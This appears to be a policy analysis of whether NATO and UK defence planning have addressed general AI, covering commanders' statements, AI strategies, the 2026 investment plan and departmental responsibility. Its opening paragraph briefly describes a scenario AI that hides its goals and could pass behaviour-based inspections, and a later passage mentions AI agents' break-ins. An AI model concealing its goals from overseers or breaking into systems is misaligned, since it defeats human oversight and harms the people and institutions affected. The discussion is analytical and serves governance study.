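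Explainability and governability are more vulnerable. A system is explainable only if somebody can follow its reasoning, and governable only if people can notice when it misbehaves and switch it off. Both become harder to achieve as the system becomes more capable than the people supervising it. The leading system in Take-Off hides its goals, so it might pass an inspection that judged it by how it behaved in tests.

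NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to put the principles into practice (NATO 2022), and the board began work on a certification standard in February 2023. ACT now co-chairs it. The board would be an obvious body to examine at what level of capability the principles stop working. This would require a standing agenda item but no new budget, and it would meet the test for uptake.

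### What NATO's leaders say about AI

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, told journalists in Brussels on 25 November 2026 that AI would be at the very core of NATO's importance, and that the allies would lose the war if they behaved like mules and slowed everything down. Digi24's *Un comandant avertizează că NATO poate pierde războiul privind inteligența artificială*, based on a report by the news agency AFP, quotes him as being "100 per cent" sure of this, a rare example of a numerical probability from the command that wrote SFA23.

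Vandier's examples were all systems that already exist. Ukrainian drones have onboard processors that let them find a target from a description without anyone steering. Software can tell whether a moving leaf hides a rabbit or a soldier. AI can also pass data between weapons that allies built to different standards, which he called wonderful news for NATO. These are large military changes, but all of them can be made with narrow AI.

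Vandier may talk about AI in this way partly because of what he sees as the main obstacle. Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament* quotes him as saying that NATO already has the technology but can't share classified data on a large scale. A commander who believes this will naturally spend his time on cloud contracts and security rules. Colonel Arnel David, who runs NATO's Task Force Maven and is responsible for giving the alliance an advantage in AI, also talked about the difficulties of adoption in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. Men in these jobs have little reason to speculate about more capable AI while their organisations are struggling to use what is already on sale.

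In his *Address* (2026) to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly in Berlin on 23 November, Rutte stressed that people must keep control of decisions made with the help of AI, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*. ACT proposed much the same remedy in SFA23, and both proposals are weak when people can't judge a machine's advice.

ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a paper from an Estonian think tank, goes further on dependence. It argues that European allies must be able to use AI, especially advanced models, in defence without the United States, and should build a complete AI industry of their own. The argument concerns today's models and a less reliable America. It would be stronger if one of those models became general AI, but a European industry would take years to build and might not catch up in time.

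### Could the planning be secret?

NATO has not published the full text of either AI strategy, the targets it sets for each ally or the results of the Future Force Study, and any of these might deal with general AI at length. NATO's Allied Command Transformation (ACT) also said in 2023 that FOE24 would support classified analysis of adversaries' future strategies and military capabilities, and of the challenges of climate change. An adversary's capabilities might well include general AI, but ACT listed climate change as a separate subject and did not list AI.

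Secrecy is a better explanation for missing details about general AI than for the absence of the subject altogether. NATO has good reason to hide which of its systems a hostile general AI could break into, but the idea that such AI might exist is no secret. The STO included a sentence about it in a public report in 2025, and the British and Canadian governments have helped to produce whole scenarios about it, so one line in the summary of the AI strategy would not have revealed anything sensitive.

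A well-funded secret plan would also be hard to hide for long, because NATO would need computers, contracts and specialists, and companies would notice. At Ankara, NATO published the first public version of its "Aggregated Demand Signal", which tells industry what capabilities the allies want. A decision to run the most capable AI on NATO's own machines would probably appear there sooner or later, or in the specifications for the warfighting cloud. A study by a dozen analysts would leave no such trace. The lack of one therefore suggests that NATO has not started spending money to prepare for general AI, but it is weak evidence about whether NATO has thought about it.

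Any classified study would also face the problem Vandier described. If the allies cannot share secret data on a large scale, a secret analysis of general AI may never reach many of the national planners who would have to act on it.

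## Did British defence policy take up the prospect of general AI?

British defence policy didn't take up the prospect of general AI until 2026, and then only in part. That June the Ministry of Defence set aside money to prepare for "Transformational AI", which is more than NATO has done in public. But the ministry didn't explain the term, and nobody in government is clearly responsible for working out what general AI would mean for the armed forces.

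### From Global Strategic Trends to a budget

The British route from foresight to spending is shorter than NATO's. DCDC describes possible futures, a defence review decides what the armed forces should be able to do, and an investment plan funds it. The UK Ministry of Defence offers *Global Strategic Trends* to people at every stage and warns that without such context they may "assume a future that conforms to preconceived ideas and assumptions". General AI is a good example of this danger, because most planners probably assume that people will keep doing most intellectual work.

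GST 7 came out eight months before *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), so the reviewers had time to use it. They were a politician, a general and a foreign policy expert, all from outside the ministry. They considered how the world might change up to 2040 and had more than 8,000 submissions to draw on. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations and promised an investment plan for autumn 2025. Janes reported in *UK DIP 2026* (2026) that the plan appeared on 30 June 2026.

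GST 7's influence is hard to trace through citations. The UK Government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) lists the reviews and audits it brings together, and GST 7 is not among them. Some of the strategy's views do match DCDC's. DCDC thought that rules "may struggle to keep pace" with AI, and the strategy predicts that international regulations "will struggle to keep pace" with innovation, but many people who have not read GST 7 would agree. In the AI chapter of the investment plan, the ministry bases its case on the defence review and the war in Ukraine. GST 7 may have influenced the plan through the review, but it would have contributed very little about general AI.

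### The 2022 strategy

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) came out two years before GST 7, so it could not have drawn on that report. But the ministry already knew the term "general AI", which appears in the strategy's diagram of five levels of autonomy. The levels range from machines that people operate to "highly autonomous" systems that make their own decisions within goals set by humans. Narrow AI begins at the third level, and general AI appears only at the fifth.

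The diagram treats autonomy and breadth of ability as the same thing. A gun that shoots down missiles without waiting for an order is highly autonomous but can do only one task, while a system that could write any staff paper might do nothing until an officer asked. A planner who relied on the diagram would picture general AI as a highly autonomous weapon and could easily miss how it would affect a headquarters.

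In the executive summary, the Ministry of Defence also promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks" from AI as it developed its security policies. ACT and DCDC later used the word "existential" too, but made no such promise. The ministry was less bold about jobs, saying it would "not simplistically assume" that AI reduces the number of people defence needs, because some problems require human creativity and judgement. That was sensible for the tools of 2022, but general AI might supply some of that creativity.

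It was unclear who would keep the promise about existential risks. The ministry wrote that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence." The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit handled policy, the Defence AI Centre handled research and technical questions, and each part of the ministry pursued the AI most relevant to its own work.

The strategy also makes the omission in GST 7 harder to excuse. DCDC belongs to the same ministry, so its analysts could have mentioned general AI in the technology pages without introducing a new or embarrassing idea.

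### The two strategies of 2025

The prime minister's introduction to the defence review and the forewords by the defence secretary and the reviewers discuss Russia, drones, faster procurement and a stronger arms industry, but don't mention general AI. In their opening chapter, the reviewers describe military systems "making decisions at machine-speed", which narrow AI systems can already do.

Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) quotes the review's core vision, for Britain to be "a leading tech-enabled defence power" by 2035 through "constant innovation at wartime pace". This concerns how quickly the armed forces adopt technology and leaves open what the technology will be able to do. Whittaker, a lawyer summarising the review in *AI and Defence*, likewise emphasises that the reviewers made AI a core part of modern warfare, though they could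 still have expected people to do most of the thinking.

The UK Government's National Security Strategy, published three weeks later, does not use the terms "general AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence". It mentions "transformative AI" once, in brackets, as an example of a field in which the first country to adopt a technology could achieve "technological predominance". Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. General AI would surely qualify, but many narrow systems together might too.

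That bracket contains one of the best reasons for a defence ministry to worry about general AI, but the strategy does not consider what Britain should do if somebody else develops it first. It comes closest when it discusses dependence. The government plans to increase its own computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, expects this to remain the smallest part of the computing that Britain uses, and hopes to get some technologies through reciprocal agreements, above all with the United States. A year later, the American export controls on Anthropic's models showed how fragile such access can be.

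By the standard applied to NATO's documents, the strategy does not take up general AI.

Parliament was pressing the ministry to move faster on AI. A parliamentary committee's report, published during the defence review, called the review "an ideal moment" to modernise the ministry's capabilities and mindset for AI, and urged closer work with American and Australian firms. Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield* describes a parliamentary warning that Britain was moving too slowly on military AI. Such criticism gives officials a reason to buy AI sooner, but no particular reason to consider how the technology might develop.

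### June 2026

On 10 June 2026 the defence secretary, the chief of the defence staff and three other leaders of the ministry wrote to everyone in defence. In the letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), they claim that AI models have progressed from basic tasks to "surpassing PhD-level intelligence". Taken literally, this comes close to saying that general AI already exists. They more likely meant that models do very well on difficult academic questions, since they treat AI in the rest of the letter as a set of tools for staff.

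They also write that the capabilities of AI models are "doubling every four months". They don't name the measure, but it is presumably the length of task that a model can complete. The ministry's spending plan runs until March 2030, which leaves time for 11 more doublings, or roughly a 2,000-fold increase. In March 2026, METR measured this length at 16 hours or more. Multiplying 16 hours by 2,000 gives a project that would take a skilled person about 16 years of full-time work.

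The trend may slow, so that figure is not a safe basis for planning. Still, the ministry's leaders cited the trend as a reason for urgency, while the ministry intends to keep Typhoon fighters flying into the 2040s and enlarge the regular Army to 76,000 in the early 2030s. Both decisions could be right even if the trend continues, but planners would have to explain why.

The letter never names general AI or superintelligence. Even so, several of its promises are ones that anybody preparing for general AI would want the ministry to make:

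- a regularly updated brief on frontier AI, including where British and hostile capabilities are heading
- an outline of the mix of forces that Britain will need "under increased automation"
- an assessment of how AI changes deterrence
- work with the US government to get access to the best American models

The Ministry of Defence now expects AI to affect "the size and shape of our workforce", a clear change of tone since 2022. None of these four promises has a deadline or a named official. The leaders say they will set out their actions and deadlines later.

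Three weeks after the letter, the ministry published *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which covers £298 billion of spending over four years. One line in its AI chapter provides £100 million for Project FRONTIER and "other enablers" "to drive preparedness for Transformational AI". The chapter capitalises "Transformational AI" as if it were a defined term but doesn't define it.

| Document | Wording | What it refers to | Commitment attached |
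|---|---|---|---|
| Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | "General AI" | A label in a diagram of autonomy | None |
| Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | "Extreme and even existential risks" | Risks that AI may create | To consider them in security policy |
| National Security Strategy, 2025 | "Transformative AI" | A field where early adopters could pull ahead | None |
| Leaders' letter, June 2026 | "Surpassing PhD-level intelligence" | Recent progress in AI models | A regular brief on frontier AI |
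| Defence Investment Plan, June 2026 | "Transformational AI" | Something to prepare for | £100 million, shared with other "enablers" |

The Ministry of Defence describes FRONTIER as its lasting way to provide decision-support software at every level of secrecy. According to a tender notice for *Programme Frontier*, apparently the same project, the ministry will start with AI tools to reduce its own cyber risk, and is seeking products that could be working on its networks within months. These are uses for the AI of 2026, though they would also help prepare for general AI, because an armed force with weak networks and too few computers would be poorly placed to use or resist it. But the chapter doesn't mention any study of how the armed forces would have to change.

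The £100 million is about one pound in every 3,000 that the plan covers, and half of what the ministry is spending on offshore patrol vessels. The plan does not show how much of it will go on preparing for Transformational AI and how much on ordinary software.

The case that the plan takes up general AI seems slightly stronger than the case that it doesn't. The plan names something very similar and funds preparation for it. On a strict reading this isn't enough, because the ministry hasn't said what it is preparing for. But a budget line with an undefined purpose is still a stronger commitment than any in the earlier documents, and officials can supply a definition later.

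The plan also leaves some of the Ministry of Defence's spending for 2030 to 2035 unallocated, which may turn out to matter more. The ministry wants to be able to respond to new threats and seize opportunities "as technology advances", and uncommitted money would be very useful if general AI arrived in the early 2030s. But its freedom is limited, because it already expects to spend at least £85 billion in those years on digital systems, ships and land forces.

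The Ministry of Defence has the least freedom with nuclear weapons, which will take between 20 and 25 per cent of the defence budget. Before the next election, it will start to define what should replace the Dreadnought submarines, which will not enter service until the early 2030s. The ministry is spending £20 million on AI that processes data from underwater surveillance. A rival with much better AI might find submarines that Britain thought were safe. The plan's nuclear chapter does not mention AI. The promised assessment of AI and deterrence could fill this gap if it is ready before officials settle the requirements for the Dreadnought replacement.

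### Who is responsible for the question?

The National Security Strategy divides the government's work on AI into building national capacity, speeding up adoption, and understanding the risks. Defence appears under adoption. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are responsible for the work on risks. The institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most capable models. The UK Government calls it the world's largest government team dedicated to AI security.

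This arrangement is reasonable because the institute recruits specialists from outside the public sector, whom the Ministry of Defence would struggle to hire, and a second team doing the same tests would waste money. The arrangement can also explain why defence documents don't estimate when general AI will arrive or describe how such a system might escape control. The ministry still doesn't ignore the institute's work. Its leaders want the two organisations to explore ways of quickly evaluating "any model, from any supplier for any task", and the ministry took part in the workshops for the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios.

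But this division of responsibility doesn't explain why defence documents contain so little about the military consequences. The institute can report that a model plans operations better than most officers do, but only the defence ministry can decide how many officers Britain should then train, or judge whether a rival with the same model would be harder to deter. The ministry could do so with a working assumption about the technology, much as it plans for pandemics without employing a large team of virologists.

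A study that the ministry commissioned shows how departments can miss the subject when each treats it as another's responsibility. In March 2024 the ministry's AI and Autonomy Unit and the Foreign Office asked RAND Europe for a short, exploratory look at how the military use of AI might create risks and opportunities at the strategic level, because earlier research had mostly concerned tactics or "non-military topics (e.g. AI safety)". They published the result, *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024), 11 days after GST 7. More detailed work was to follow and to inform Britain's diplomacy on these issues.

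That question was worth asking, but it starts from how armed forces use AI. The first general AI will probably belong to a company, and it could change the balance of power before any army uses it. Calling AI safety "non-military" also looks doubtful after the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026, since a similar break-in at a foreign defence ministry could cause a military crisis.

The Ministry of Defence's other work on the responsible use of AI is narrower still. In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry assesses how well its own organisations apply its ethical principles, and states that the report "does not address wider impacts of AI adoption".

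The ministry has made a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce responsible for getting AI to the front line. The taskforce has £100 million, reports directly to the chief of the defence staff, and works in sprints of six to nine months. The Defence AI Centre seems to run FRONTIER, but the investment plan does not make anybody responsible for preparedness as such. A new AI Expert Advisory Group could take an interest, though advisers can't change a force plan. In 2026 the ministry also advertised for an AI chief on up to £185,000 a year, but the duties quoted in City AM's *MoD looks to hire AI chief on £185,000* concern data and information.

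The obvious place to settle responsibility is the new Defence Strategic Approach to AI, which the ministry promised in both the letter and the plan. The ministry gave no publication date, and politics may delay the document further. John Healey signed the letter as defence secretary, but by the end of the month Dan Jarvis had replaced him and signed the foreword to the plan. The Ministry of Defence's web page for the plan now says it was published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so the decision falls to ministers who may have different priorities.

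The ministry must report to Parliament every year on how it is carrying out the plan, and the first report is due by July 2027. MPs could use the report to ask what Transformational AI is and who is preparing for it.
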